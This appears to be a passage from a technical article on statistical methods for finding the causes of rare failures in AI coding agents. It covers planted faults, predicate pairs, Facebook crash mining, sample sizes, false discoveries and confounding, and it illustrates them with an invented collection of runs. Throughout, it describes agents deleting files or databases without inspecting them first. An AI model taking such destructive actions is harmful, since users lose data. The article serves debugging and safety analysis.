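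Sharma also added harmless faults. In an earlier version without them, blaming the earliest faulty message scored 100%, because there was nothing else to blame. In the final version, repairing one message at a time identified every single and combined cause. It identified none of the cases where either fault alone could cause the loss, because the unrepaired fault still caused it. These agents were fixed programs with no language model, so each repair had an exact result. With a language model, researchers would have to run each case many times.

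Planting realistic faults is difficult. *CatchBench* (2026) requires that a planted fault match a documented kind of fault, that no trivial method can detect it, that runs with and without it look comparable, that its label doesn't depend on a detector, and that people confirm it is real. Neither of the benchmark's two datasets has met the last requirement. A collection of 660 runs had only 16 places where one type of fault could be planted.

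For the coding agent, a developer could run tasks in a sealed copy of its environment and plant several conditions at different rates:

- a project template with a dangerous cleanup script
- an out-of-date note saying that a database is disposable
- a shared disk combined with a broken folder-listing tool, harmful only together
- an alarming but harmless warning message

The developer would run the agent repeatedly with and without each condition to establish which conditions cause deletions and how often. The developer would then put all the traces through the same labelling, scoring and elimination as real traces, without revealing the planted conditions.

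The results would show which causes the method recovers, which it merges, and how rare a cause can be before it disappears from the list. They would also help explain a missing cause. If the template never appeared, the labeller might have missed its failures, the predicates might not describe it, or elimination might have removed its runs along with another predicate's. Two causes that always occur together would be particularly hard to separate, because elimination would treat one as a duplicate of the other. Recovering the planted causes would be only indirect evidence that the method works on real failures, whose causes may be more complicated.

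### When two conditions combine

A predicate can also be too broad because it is only part of the dangerous condition. Suppose 30,000 runs in the invented collection used a shared disk, and 138 of them failed. Dividing the runs by both B and shared-disk use shows much more clearly which runs tend to fail than dividing them by either one alone.

| | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
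| B, on a shared disk | 400 | 108 | 27% |
| B, elsewhere | 1,600 | 12 | 0.75% |
| Shared disk, without B | 29,600 | 30 | 0.10% |
| Neither | 968,400 | 100 | 0.01% |

Considered separately, runs with B fail 6% of the time and runs on a shared disk fail 0.46% of the time. Uninspected deletions on a shared disk fail more than a quarter of the time, which can't be inferred from either rate. Without B, the shared disk multiplies the failure rate by about 10. If it did the same for runs with B, their rate would rise from 0.75% to about 7%, but the actual rate is almost four times that.

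The combination also suggests requiring an inspection only before deletions on a shared disk. This would affect far fewer runs than requiring one everywhere, and it would target 108 of the 250 failures.

Elimination can hide such a combination if the ranking contains only single predicates. Choosing B removes all 108 of these failures, which lowers the failure rate for the shared disk from 0.46% to 0.10%. If the first ranking includes "B on a shared disk", that combination comes first, with an Importance of about 0.40, four times that of B alone.

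### Searching through the combinations

Combined conditions are hard to find because there are so many combinations to test. With 211 yes-or-no predicates, there are 22,155 pairs, about 1.5 million triples and 3.3 billion sets of five. The 202,998 predicates in MOSS would make more than 20 billion pairs.

*Applications of Static Analysis and Program Structure in Statistical Debugging* (Arumuga Nainar, 2012) limits the search to pairs of predicates joined by "and" or "or." Before calculating a pair's exact score, the method uses the counts for its two parts to find the highest score the pair could have. For example, an "and" pair can't be true in more failures than either part. If that highest score is no better than the score of a predicate already found, the method skips the pair. It also skips pairs whose parts are far apart in the program, because an engineer would struggle to understand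 the connection. Together these shortcuts cut the average analysis time from 21 minutes to just over one minute.

A pair of conditions joined by "and" ranked first for 86% of 130 small programs with one planted bug each. Arumuga Nainar compared the results by hand and found the results with pairs more useful than those without for 68 programs, equally useful for 46 and less useful for 16, so the higher scores meant better explanations for only about half the programs.

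With so many pairs of conditions to choose from, some will match the failures by luck. This may have happened with EXIF, the image program whose loading function sometimes returned early. In a new set of 1,000 runs, the early return occurred in all 66 failures but also in 335 successes, so it scored only 0.019. Combining it with a second condition raised the score to 0.941, but after a couple of hours with the source code, Arumuga Nainar couldn't explain what the second condition had to do with the bug.

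The upper limit on a pair's score is less useful when failures are rare. Out of almost a million successes, B is true in 1,880 and the shared disk in 29,862. From these counts alone, the two might never occur together in a success, so the highest possible failure rate for the pair is 100%. The same is true of most pairs of uncommon predicates. Even after finding "B on a shared disk," the method could rule out such a pair only if one of its predicates was true in four or fewer failures.

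Pairing conditions can also bring back after-effects that Increase had removed. Arumuga Nainar counts an "and" pair as observed and false whenever either part is false, even if the run never reached the other part's observation point. For example, C, "an attempt to restore deleted data returned an error," has an Increase of zero because only failures attempted a restore. But the pair of C and "automatic approval was on" counts as observed in all 700,000 runs with automatic approval off, so its Increase is almost 1. Counting a pair as observed only when the run reached both observation points prevents this.

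### Pattern mining on crash reports at Facebook

The largest practical applications of these ideas have been to app crashes. *Debugging Crashes using Continuous Contrast Set Mining* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook engineers, who monitored millions of crash reports a day, searched for combinations of features that distinguished one group of crashes from others.

The search starts with single features, such as an operating system version. It keeps a feature if its frequency differs between groups by more than a chosen minimum and the difference passes a significance test. It then combines the remaining features and tests the combinations, using a stricter threshold at each level to allow for the growing number of tests. Discarding the other features makes the search manageable, but it also means the search never tests a combination of features whose individual frequencies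 differ too little between groups.

Qian and colleagues adapted the method to handle numerical features directly and applied it to 60,000 crashes in which iPhones or iPads had run out of memory. It was fast, producing an average of 1,120 patterns in 458 seconds, but that is far too many for an engineer to read without a good ranking.

Murali, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Statistical Root Cause Analysis on App Telemetry*, also used the order of events. Their system, Minesweeper, looks for sequences that are more common before a crash or bug report than in other sessions, allowing other events in between. A sequence can't occur in more traces than any part of it, so if too few traces contain "open the configuration file, then delete the database," Minesweeper doesn't need to check longer sequences that begin with it.

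Minesweeper reduces redundancy without discarding runs by grouping patterns that occur in nearly the same failing traces and showing only the best one from each group. Facebook's engineers typically grouped patterns when the traces containing both made up more than 90% of the traces containing either, which removed 85 to 90% of the patterns. B and D would be grouped, since 118 of the 121 failures with either one have both.

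In one case, crashes more than tripled after an app update. An engineer compared 50,000 crash reports from the new version with 50,000 from the old one and got results in under two minutes. The new crashes were associated with older operating systems and empty data fields, which led engineers to a faulty change in how the app encoded its data.

Murali and colleagues tested Minesweeper on 34 pairs of crash or bug spikes that the system had linked because their patterns were similar. In 29 pairs, the same code change had fixed both spikes. The paper reports this as more than 85% accuracy in identifying root causes, but the result shows that the patterns can group related problems, not that an engineer could identify the cause from them.

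Two details of Minesweeper would need to change for rare agent failures. It ignores patterns below a minimum frequency in each group, and it counts a pattern ignored among the successes as never occurring there. With a 1% minimum, it would ignore B's 1,880 successes, which are only 0.19% of all successes, and B's failure rate would appear to be 100% instead of 6%. The developer can avoid this error by searching for patterns in the 250 failures and then counting each one in all the successes.

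The other difficulty is the length of agent traces. Minesweeper's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of traces, but much faster with their length. Its hardest tests used 20,000 traces per group, a median of 70 events per trace and patterns of at most five events. Searching only the steps just before an observation point, such as the first command that changes a database, would keep the running time manageable but miss combinations that include something much earlier in the run. Adding the run's settings and a few early events as separate predicates would recover some of these combinations.

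## How many failures are needed

The invented collection holds a million runs but only 250 failures, which limits what a developer can learn from it about deletions. Another 250 failures would make the results much more precise, while another million successes would help only slightly.

### The 2005 estimate

Liblit and colleagues collected roughly 32,000 runs per program and, after their case studies, calculated how many they had needed. For each bug, they took a predicate already known to predict it well and recalculated its Importance score from smaller sets of runs. They considered a set large enough if the score was less than 0.2 below its value on the full data.

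| Program and bug | Runs needed | Failures with the predicate true in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythmbox, bug 2 | 100 | 35 |
| MOSS, bug 5 | 300 | 21 |
| EXIF, bug 1 | 2,000 | 28 |
| MOSS, bug 2 | 3,000 | 10 |
| EXIF, bug 3 | 21,000 | 13 |

The number of runs needed to find a bug varied widely, but the number of failures needed was between 10 and 40 for every bug. The third EXIF bug needed 21,000 runs because it caused only 21 failures in about 33,000 runs. With 2,000 runs, the other two EXIF bugs would have been found, but not this one.

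Suppose a developer needs F failures in which a predicate is true, and such failures make up a share p of all runs. In N runs, the developer can expect N × p of them. Setting this equal to F gives

N = F ÷ p

Collecting 20 failures from a one-in-a-million cause therefore takes 20 million runs on average. With that many runs, the developer would have only a slightly better than even chance of getting all 20. They would need about 28 million runs for a 95% chance. In the invented collection, a cause has to account for 20 of the 250 failures to reach the same number. Similar arithmetic applies to a randomized trial of a suspected condition.

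Seeing a rare failure once takes far fewer runs than collecting enough examples to explain it. Liblit and colleagues calculated in 2003 that if an event happens in one run in 100, and the program performs only one check in 1,000, it takes 230,258 runs to have a 90% chance of recording the event at least once. Microsoft Office XP's first-year buyers would have produced that many runs every 19 minutes if each had used Word twice a week. Agent traces record nearly everything, so a one-in-a-million failure has a 90% chance of appearing within 2.3 million runs. A developer will probably see such a failure several times before having enough examples to explain it.

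The range of 10 to 40 is only a rough guide for agents. The researchers already knew which predicates to follow, so they didn't have to pick them out from thousands of coincidences. Their tolerance of 0.2 also makes sense only for high scores. B, "the agent deleted a file or folder without inspecting it first," has an Importance of only 0.101, so it would pass their test with any number of runs.

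Some causes will not have produced any failures yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next run fails in a way nobody has seen. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If five of the 250 failures were the only ones of their type, the estimate would be five in a million. A developer who keeps checking this estimate and stops testing when it looks low may have stopped when it was low by chance. The paper's method gives an upper limit that accounts for repeated checking. On real coding-agent traces, this limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit with a simple correction for repeated checking. The method can help a developer decide when to stop testing, but it doesn't identify the conditions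 behind the unseen failures.

### Relative precision and the Defects4J study

The *coefficient of variation* measures how uncertain an estimate is relative to its size, as its standard error divided by its expected value. For the failure rate of a rare event, it is roughly 1 ÷ √(number of failures), which is 6% with 250 failures, 22% with 20 and 50% with four.

Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2019), in *The Impact of Rare Failures on Statistical Fault Localization*, calculated the coefficient of variation of three rates for Defects4J, a collection of 395 faulty versions of six Java programs. The faults are real, but on average only two to four tests per version fail. The rates were the overall failure rate, the share of failures that execute a given statement, and the failure rate among tests that execute that statement. The average coefficients for the six programs ranged from 49% to 92%.

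Two of the programs show that the total number of tests matters little. Closure had 3,351 tests per version and Mockito had 671, but both averaged three failures and had a coefficient of variation of about 58% for the overall failure rate.

Küçük and colleagues then ranked statements with the Ochiai formula and measured how much code a developer would have to examine before reaching the fault. The amount tended to be larger when there were few failures and the coefficients of variation were high. They attribute the exceptions to each version having at least one test that reveals its fault. One such test can narrow the search considerably, but failures in real use don't come from tests designed to expose them.

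The researchers also enlarged 40 sets of tests by combining the tests for two versions of the same program. The ranking was no worse in 35 cases, and better in several of those. This only weakly supports collecting more data, since "no worse" includes no change. They left the more direct experiment, removing or adding failing tests, for later work. They advise calculating the coefficients of variation before trusting a ranking, which takes almost no effort once the spectrum exists.

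### False discoveries

The 2005 test for a positive Increase used a 95% confidence interval, so an irrelevant predicate would pass by chance about 2.5% of the time. Out of 100,000 irrelevant predicates, about 2,500 would pass, which is ten times the number of failures in the invented collection.

The actual number can be much lower. For Rhythmbox, 2.5% would have been about 21,000 predicates, but only 537 survived, presumably because most of the others never varied. Agent predicates chosen because they vary between runs would get less of this protection.

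Ordinary significance tests make the problem worse when failures are rare, because they assume that the counts follow a bell curve. Suppose a predicate is true in only one run, and that run fails. Its Increase is 0.99975. A standard test for the difference between two proportions puts this 63 standard errors from zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence even though chance could easily produce it. One run in 4,000 fails, so among 100,000 irrelevant predicates that are each true in one run, about 25 would be true only in a failing run.

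Fisher's exact test avoids the error by counting possibilities directly. It fixes the number of runs in which the predicate is true and calculates how often a random selection of that many runs would contain at least as many failures as were observed. For one failure in one run, the probability is one in 4,000. For two failures in two runs, it is about one in 16 million, and for the project name that occurred in six runs, three of which failed, it is about one in 3 billion.

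Geneticists have the same difficulty when they compare people with and without a rare disease. Bi and Lee (2021), in *Scalable and Robust Regression Methods for Phenome-Wide Association Analysis*, report that 85% of 1,688 yes-or-no traits in the UK Biobank health database had fewer than one case per 100 people without the trait. When cases are this rare, tests that assume a bell curve produce too many false positives. One remedy is a *saddlepoint approximation*, which uses the full shape of the distribution instead of only its average and spread. It is useful when a test must also adjust for other variables, which Fisher's test cannot easily do. However, *Computationally efficient meta-analysis of gene-based tests using summary statistics* reports that applying two such corrections together sometimes made a test too strict.

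An exact test gives the right probability for one predicate, but a developer testing 100,000 predicates also needs a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of predicates, which gives a threshold of one in 2 million. This keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5%. The project name easily passes this threshold, but a predicate with one failure in one run does not.

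The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted predicates that are irrelevant:

1. Sort the predicates by p-value, the probability from the exact test, starting with the smallest.
2. Find the last predicate whose p-value is at most 0.05 × its position in the list ÷ the total number of predicates.
3. Accept that predicate and every one before it.

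If this accepts 400 of 100,000 predicates, about 20 of the 400 may be irrelevant, which is usually tolerable for a list of leads that somebody will investigate. But near-duplicates of a real cause loosen the threshold for all the other predicates. If 300 of the 400 describe the same real cause in different words, the 20 false leads could make up a fifth of the remaining 100.

Either correction must count every predicate the developer tried. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects across all the comparisons it runs, including ones the user might not have reported. For agent traces, the count should include any combinations of predicates and any hypotheses that a model proposed and rejected after looking at the outcomes.

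The next table shows how this affects detection. For a predicate that is true in 30% of successes, like automatic approval, the table gives the share of failures in which the predicate must be true for an 80% chance of detecting it. The figures are approximate, especially for 20 failures.

| Failures | Testing one predicate | Testing 100,000 predicates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 88% |
| 40 | 51% | 72% |
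| 250 | 38% | 47% |

Automatic approval was on in 60% of the 250 failures, so the developer would easily detect its link to the failures. With only 20 failures, they would probably detect the link if they had suspected it from the start, but not if they were searching through 100,000 predicates. Choosing a few predicates in advance can therefore help as much as collecting many more failures.

### Confirmation on later traces

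A developer can also search one set of traces and test the results on another. *Chromosome 1q21.2 and additional loci influence risk of spontaneous coronary artery dissection* describes such a search for genetic variants associated with tears in the heart's arteries. The researchers tested 6,690,240 variants, using a significance threshold of one in 20 million. They retested the variants that passed in a replication stage, with a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of variants retested.

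Searching all 250 failures and testing the surviving predicates on new runs is better than splitting the failures in half, which would leave only 125 for the search. If 20 predicates survive and the next million runs contain another 250 failures, each predicate has to pass a threshold of only 0.0025. The second test also gives a fairer estimate of each association's strength, because the predicates at the top of the first list ranked high partly by luck.

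Later traces are a tougher test than a random half of the old ones, because the two halves would share many users and projects. But the agent may have changed in the meantime, so a predicate that no longer predicts failure could have been a coincidence, or it could describe a real cause that a new model version has removed.

### Reading all the failures and a sample of successes

Because failures carry most of the information, a developer doesn't need to read every success. Epidemiologists have long used *case-control sampling*, in which they study everyone with a disease and a sample of people without it. When a predicate has little or no association with failure, the standard error of its log odds ratio is proportional to

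√(1 ÷ failures + 1 ÷ successes)

With all 250 failures and 2,500 randomly chosen successes, the standard error is about 5% larger than with all 999,750 successes. At five cents a trace, the price used earlier, reading these 2,750 traces costs about $138 instead of $50,000 for all one million.

| Successes per failure | Traces to read | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 41% |
| 4 | 1,250 | 12% |
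| 10 | 2,750 | 5% |
| 50 | 12,750 | 1% |

*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves a general version of this result. As events become rarer, the precision of the estimated weights depends on the number of events instead of the total amount of data. Discarding most of the non-events barely reduces this precision, if the rest still far outnumber the events. Copying the events to balance the data, a common practice in machine learning, takes more computation and can make the estimates less precise.

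Epidemiologists have an old rule of thumb that collecting more than four controls per case is hardly worthwhile. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, point out that the rule assumes a significance threshold of 0.05. In one of their examples, the threshold is one in 20 million, and the chance of detecting an association rises from 65% with four controls per case to 78% with ten and 84% with 50. A developer who tests thousands of predicates also needs a stricter threshold, and so has a similar reason to read more successful traces per failure.

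The rule also fails for conditions that are rare among successes, such as B. B is true in 1,880 of the 999,750 successes, so a random 2,500 would include about five. The standard error of B's log odds ratio would be almost four times as large as with the full data. Sampling only runs that reached B's observation point, the deletion of a file or folder, solves this. Of the successes, 19,870 reached that point, and B is true in 9.5% of them. A random sample of 1,300 of these, ten for each of the 130 failures that reached the same point, would include about 123 with B. The standard error would then be about 4% larger than if the developer read all 19,870.

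### Recovering rates from the sample

Odds ratios still need no correction, but the developer has to count each of the 2,500 sampled successes as about 400 runs before calculating Failure, Context, Increase or Importance. If the sampling rate differs between groups, each group needs its own weight.

In a logistic regression, keeping only a sample of the successes biases only the intercept, which sets the overall failure rate. Adding the logarithm of the share of successes kept, here log(2,500 ÷ 999,750) or about −6, corrects it. Wang shows that this correction gives more precise results than weighting the successes, as long as the model is right.

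If the model is wrong, the choice of sample can matter a great deal. Fithian and Hastie (2014) give an invented example in *Local case-control sampling*. Eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else, but the regression assumes oatmeal has the same effect on both groups. On the full population, the regression finds that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. On a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the figure is 0.44, so oatmeal appears protective. People without a family history have very little influence on the first result, because their risk is tiny, but much more on the second.

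An approval setting could behave like the oatmeal if it made deletions more likely on shared disks and less likely on other disks. Weighting the successes would make the sampled result match the full-data result, but the full-data result also hides the difference between the two kinds of disk. Adding the combination of approval setting and disk type as a predicate is more informative.

Fithian and Hastie also propose using a rough first model to choose the sample. The model predicts each run's chance of failure, and the developer is more likely to keep a run if the model gave its actual outcome a low probability. For rare failures, this means keeping nearly all the failures and the successes with a high predicted chance of failure. If both this model and the one fitted to the sample are sound, the estimates have only twice the variance they would have with the full data, even when the sample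 is a tiny fraction of it. The first model needs predicates for every run, so it would have to rely on cheap ones such as settings and tool calls. The developer could then pay for a language model to read only the selected traces.

### Regression with few failures

Regression can estimate the effects of several predicates at once, but it breaks down if some combination of them perfectly separates failures from successes. For instance, if a predicate is true in some failures and no successes, its best-fitting weight is infinite. Software may still print a large number, but its size depends mainly on when the calculation stopped. Rahman and Sultana (2017), in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, note that this *separation* can happen even in large samples if there are enough strong predictors.

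A traditional safeguard is to allow one predicate for every ten failures, or 25 predicates for the invented collection. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* disputes the basis for this rule. Firth's method is a more direct remedy, which adds a penalty that keeps the weights finite. In the simplest models, which have a separate failure rate for every combination of predicates, it is equivalent to adding a half to every cell of the table, as described earlier.

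When failures are rare, the half a failed run that Firth's method adds can greatly raise an estimated failure rate. If a combination occurred in six runs and none failed, Firth's method would estimate its failure rate as 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 7%, nearly 300 times the base rate. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* (Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki, 2026) shows the same effect in data on 2,717 joint surgeries, 15 of which led to infections. Switching to Firth's method raised the estimated infection rate for smokers from 1.7% to 2.2%.

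Two corrections make the average predicted rate match the observed one. One re-estimates the intercept after fitting the model, and the other adds a variable that marks the artificial half-runs. On the same data, they gave predicted infection rates of 1.9% and 1.5% for smokers, so the choice of correction affects the estimate when infections are this rare. For agents, Firth's method is therefore safer for comparing the odds of failure than for estimating how many failures a fix would prevent.

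### Runs that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that runs are independent, but real runs come in clusters from the same user, project, task or starting point. For example, the project name that occurred in six runs had three failures. If those runs were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 3 billion tries. But one user may have repeated the same request until the agent deleted something three times, which would make the three failures a single incident.

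The *design effect* measures how much clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For clusters of m runs each, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives it as

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent runs. The same calculation converts the number of failures to an effective number of failures.

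Suppose the million runs came from 10,000 users with 100 runs each. ρ is roughly the chance that a run fails given that another run by the same user failed.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 126 |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 42 |
| 0.30 | 30.7 | 8 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective number of failures. At 0.05, the whole collection is equivalent to about 42 independent failures, close to the number sometimes needed for a single bug in 2005. These figures apply to predicates that stay the same in all of a user's runs, as an approval setting might. The loss is usually smaller for predicates that vary from run to run.

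There seems to be no published figure for ρ for rare harmful actions. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of general assistants, and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 between attempts at the same question. But those correlations are for wrong answers, which are much more common than harmful actions such as deleting a database.

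Ignoring clusters doesn't change the estimate but makes it look too certain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that treating every row of one dataset as independent would have inflated its effective size more than a hundredfold. Repeated labels also add little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

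A simple remedy is to analyse clusters instead of runs. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes a study that had five attempts at each of 15 tasks and treated the data as 15 tasks instead of 75 attempts. Another option is a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws random samples from the data and recalculates the score each time. The developer has to sample users or tasks and include all the runs from each one, or the results will again look too certain.

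These methods need a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 for the usual cluster-adjusted standard errors, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate can have a rate of 8 to 12%. For rare failures, the number of users with at least one failure is probably a better guide than the total number of users. If all 250 failures came from 12 users, the other 9,988 users would add little information.

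When a developer can choose which new runs to collect, trying more tasks is more useful than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of spending 400 runs on estimating an agent's average success rate. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between attempts at the same task, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten tasks.

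## Confounding: conditions that predict failure without causing it

A predicate can be strongly associated with failure, even in a huge number of independent runs, without affecting it. In the invented collection, automatic approval was on in 300,000 runs, including 150 failures, and off in 700,000 runs, including 100 failures. Runs with the setting on failed 3.5 times as often. A developer who assumed that the setting caused this difference would expect to prevent about 107 of the 250 failures by turning it off.

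Suppose 300,000 of the runs were infrastructure work, such as changing servers and databases, and the other 700,000 were small edits to code.

| | Automatic approval on | Automatic approval off | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure work | 144 failures in 240,000 runs (0.06%) | 36 failures in 60,000 runs (0.06%) | 1 |
| Small edits | 6 failures in 60,000 runs (0.01%) | 64 failures in 640,000 runs (0.01%) | 1 |
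| All runs | 150 failures in 300,000 runs (0.05%) | 100 failures in 700,000 runs (0.014%) | 3.5 |

Within each task type, automatic approval makes no difference to the failure rate. Infrastructure work fails six times as often as small edits, and it makes up 80% of the runs with automatic approval but about 9% of the others. Task type is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both whether the predicate is true and whether the run fails.

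The adjusted result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the smaller groups contain only 36 infrastructure failures and six small-edit failures. A 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio within task types runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. Manual approval may prevent few deletions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests, and a person who approves nearly everything may also approve a harmful command.

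### The back-door condition

A causal diagram of this problem has a point for each factor and an arrow from each cause to its effect. One arrow goes from task type to the approval setting, because people choose the setting based on the task. Another goes from task type to failure. A third goes from the approval setting to failure and represents the effect the developer wants to measure, which may be zero.

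Two routes connect the setting to failure. One follows the third arrow, and the other goes backwards from the setting to the task type and then forwards to failure. The second route is called a *back-door path* because it starts with an arrow pointing into the setting. It creates an association between the setting and failure even if the setting has no effect on failure.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out when adjustment removes such associations. Under his *back-door condition*, a set of factors is sufficient if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the condition under study affects. Siebert (2022), in *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering*, gives the resulting formula, which for this example is

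failure rate if the setting were always on = sum over task types of (failure rate with the setting on × share of all runs with that task type)

With the setting on, the weighted failure rate is 0.06% × 0.3 + 0.01% × 0.7, or 0.025%. The same calculation with the setting off also gives 0.025%, so the estimated effect is zero. The original comparison was misleading because the mix of tasks differed between the two settings.

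The formula is reliable only if the diagram is correct. If people also use automatic approval more on projects without backups, and the diagram omits backups, adjusting for task type leaves a back-door path open. Data can reveal errors in a diagram but can't prove that it is complete. For example, if a diagram shows a user's experience affecting only the choice of setting, experience should not predict failure among runs with the same task type and setting. If it does, the diagram needs another arrow.

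### Causal methods in software debugging

Confounding also occurs in ordinary programs. If a faulty branch decides whether ten harmless lines run, those lines may run mostly in failures and look as suspicious as the branch. In *Statistical causal analysis for fault localization*, Baah concluded that existing suspiciousness scores find the parts of a program most associated with failure, which are not necessarily the parts that cause it.

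Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2010), in *Causal inference for statistical fault localization*, used a program's own structure to find the confounders. A tool can derive a *dependence graph* from source code, showing which statements decide whether others run and which supply values that others use. Baah and colleagues applied the back-door condition to this graph to justify a linear model. Abou Assi, Trad and Masri (2017), in *ACDC*, write it as

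Y = α + τT + βC + ε

Y is 1 if the run failed, T is 1 if the run executed the statement under study, and C is 1 if the run executed the branch that directly controls that statement. The method fits a separate model for each statement and uses τ, the estimated effect of executing that statement, as its suspiciousness score.

This model is closely related to Increase, the score from the 2005 method. A statement normally runs only if the run has reached the branch that controls it. When this holds, the model's τ is the failure rate when the statement ran minus the failure rate when the run reached the branch but skipped the statement. Increase is the same difference, scaled down. For B, "the agent deleted a file or folder without inspecting it first," the difference is 5.94 percentage points and Increase is 5.35.

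An observation point therefore already adjusts for one confounder, whether the run reached that point. This helps with B but not with automatic approval, because every run has an approval setting.

Abou Assi and colleagues report that the linear model located faults significantly better than existing scores in tests on 168 faulty versions of nine programs. They also point out that its assumptions are weak. The model treats the controlling branch as the only confounder, although influence can pass through several statements, and it assumes that executing a faulty statement causes a failure, although such a statement often runs without causing one.

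Gore and Reynolds (2012), in *Reducing confounding bias in predicate-level statistical debugging metrics*, extended the approach from statements to predicates. Their model addresses the bias from controlling branches and also *failure-flow* bias, in which a fault that has already occurred makes later predicates look suspicious. They report significant improvements to various predicate-based methods. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Mitigating the Dependence Confounding Effect for Effective Predicate-Based Statistical Fault Localization*, then also accounted for confounding through the data that predicates use.

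Research applying Pearl's methods to fault localization is fairly narrow. Siebert found 16 such papers, and 14 of them directly extended the work of Baah, Podgurski and Harrold.

### UniVal

Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021) ran the largest test of these methods in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*. Their system, UniVal, first rewrites a program so that the result of each branch or loop condition becomes a variable, which lets it treat conditions and ordinary variables the same way.

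For each variable, UniVal trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether a run fails. The inputs are the variable's value and, as confounders, the values the program used to compute it. UniVal then predicts every run's outcome under different values of the variable and averages the predictions for each value. The variable's score is the largest difference between two of these averages.

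One example is a real bug in Google's Closure compiler, where a condition used "less than" instead of "less than or equal to." Only two of 6,050 tests failed, a rate close to the base rate in the invented collection. Ochiai and DStar, two of the standard formulas, tied the faulty condition with 23 other items and ranked it 17th. UniVal ranked it first among the conditions and fifth overall. A harmless loop inside the faulty branch ranked 18th. When the researchers stopped adjusting the loop's score for the faulty condition, the loop moved up to 14th and overtook the faulty condition.

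Across 17 programs and seven competing methods, UniVal did worse in only seven of 119 comparisons. This doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adjusting for confounders, because UniVal also uses more information about variables than most of its competitors. But an improved version of the 2010 linear model, which also adjusts for confounders, nearly always came second. UniVal took about 56 seconds on average, compared with about four for the standard formulas.

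Adjusting for confounding one statement at a time can still miss faults that need two conditions. Feyzi and Parsa (2017), in *Inforence*, give the example of a calculator that returns a wrong answer only if a faulty line and another line both run. Ochiai ranks a harmless division first, while Feyzi and Parsa's method, which looks for groups of related statements before estimating causal effects, ranks the faulty line first. In programs with three to six bugs, their method required examining fewer statements to reach a fault than a 2011 version of Baah's method. A developer of agents could likewise estimate the effect of "B on a shared disk" as a single condition.

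### Drawing the diagram for an agent

No tool can derive a comparable dependence graph for an agent's decisions. Before each action, the model reads its context, which usually includes most of the run so far. An instruction at step 1 can affect a command at step 200, and so can any event in between. Without other knowledge, the graph needs an arrow from every event to every later one.

The order of events at least rules out causal arrows from later events to earlier ones. The harness that carries out the model's tool calls also has an ordinary dependence graph, so a developer can check in its code, for instance, that the agent asks for permission only when automatic approval is off.

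When the condition is a setting, most of the factors that influence both the setting and the failure lie outside the trace. A person chose the setting before the run began, perhaps because of their experience, their employer's rules or the value of the data. The developer has to find out how people make that choice and record their reasons.

The trace is more complete for the agent's own actions. An action depends only on the context, the model and chance, so whatever led the agent to delete a folder without inspecting it must have acted through one of these. The value of the folder's contents affects the harm, but it can't affect the choice unless the context contains evidence of it. In principle, adjusting for the full context, the model version and its sampling settings would therefore close every back-door path into an action.

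Two traces almost never share a long context unless someone restarts an agent from a recorded point, so the developer has to summarise the context with a few variables. Anything the summary omits can still be a confounder.

A language model could help with this summary by reading only the user's request and the initial state of the project, and grading how likely the work is to put valuable data at risk. The developer could then compare approval settings among runs with the same grade. As with failure labels, the model shouldn't see the setting or anything that happened later.

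### Difficulty, users and versions

Task difficulty can make long runs look like a cause of failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were longer than successful ones for every agent and benchmark it compared, by 12.6% to 82.5% for two of the agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that harder tasks led to longer runs for all 19 agents it studied, but when it compared agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer on average. The first finding alone is therefore not a good reason to stop long runs early.

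The second comparison, which holds the task fixed across different agents, is also confounded, because a more capable agent may both work longer and succeed more often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* acknowledges that length reflects both difficulty and capability. Comparing repeated runs of the same agent on the same task holds both fixed.

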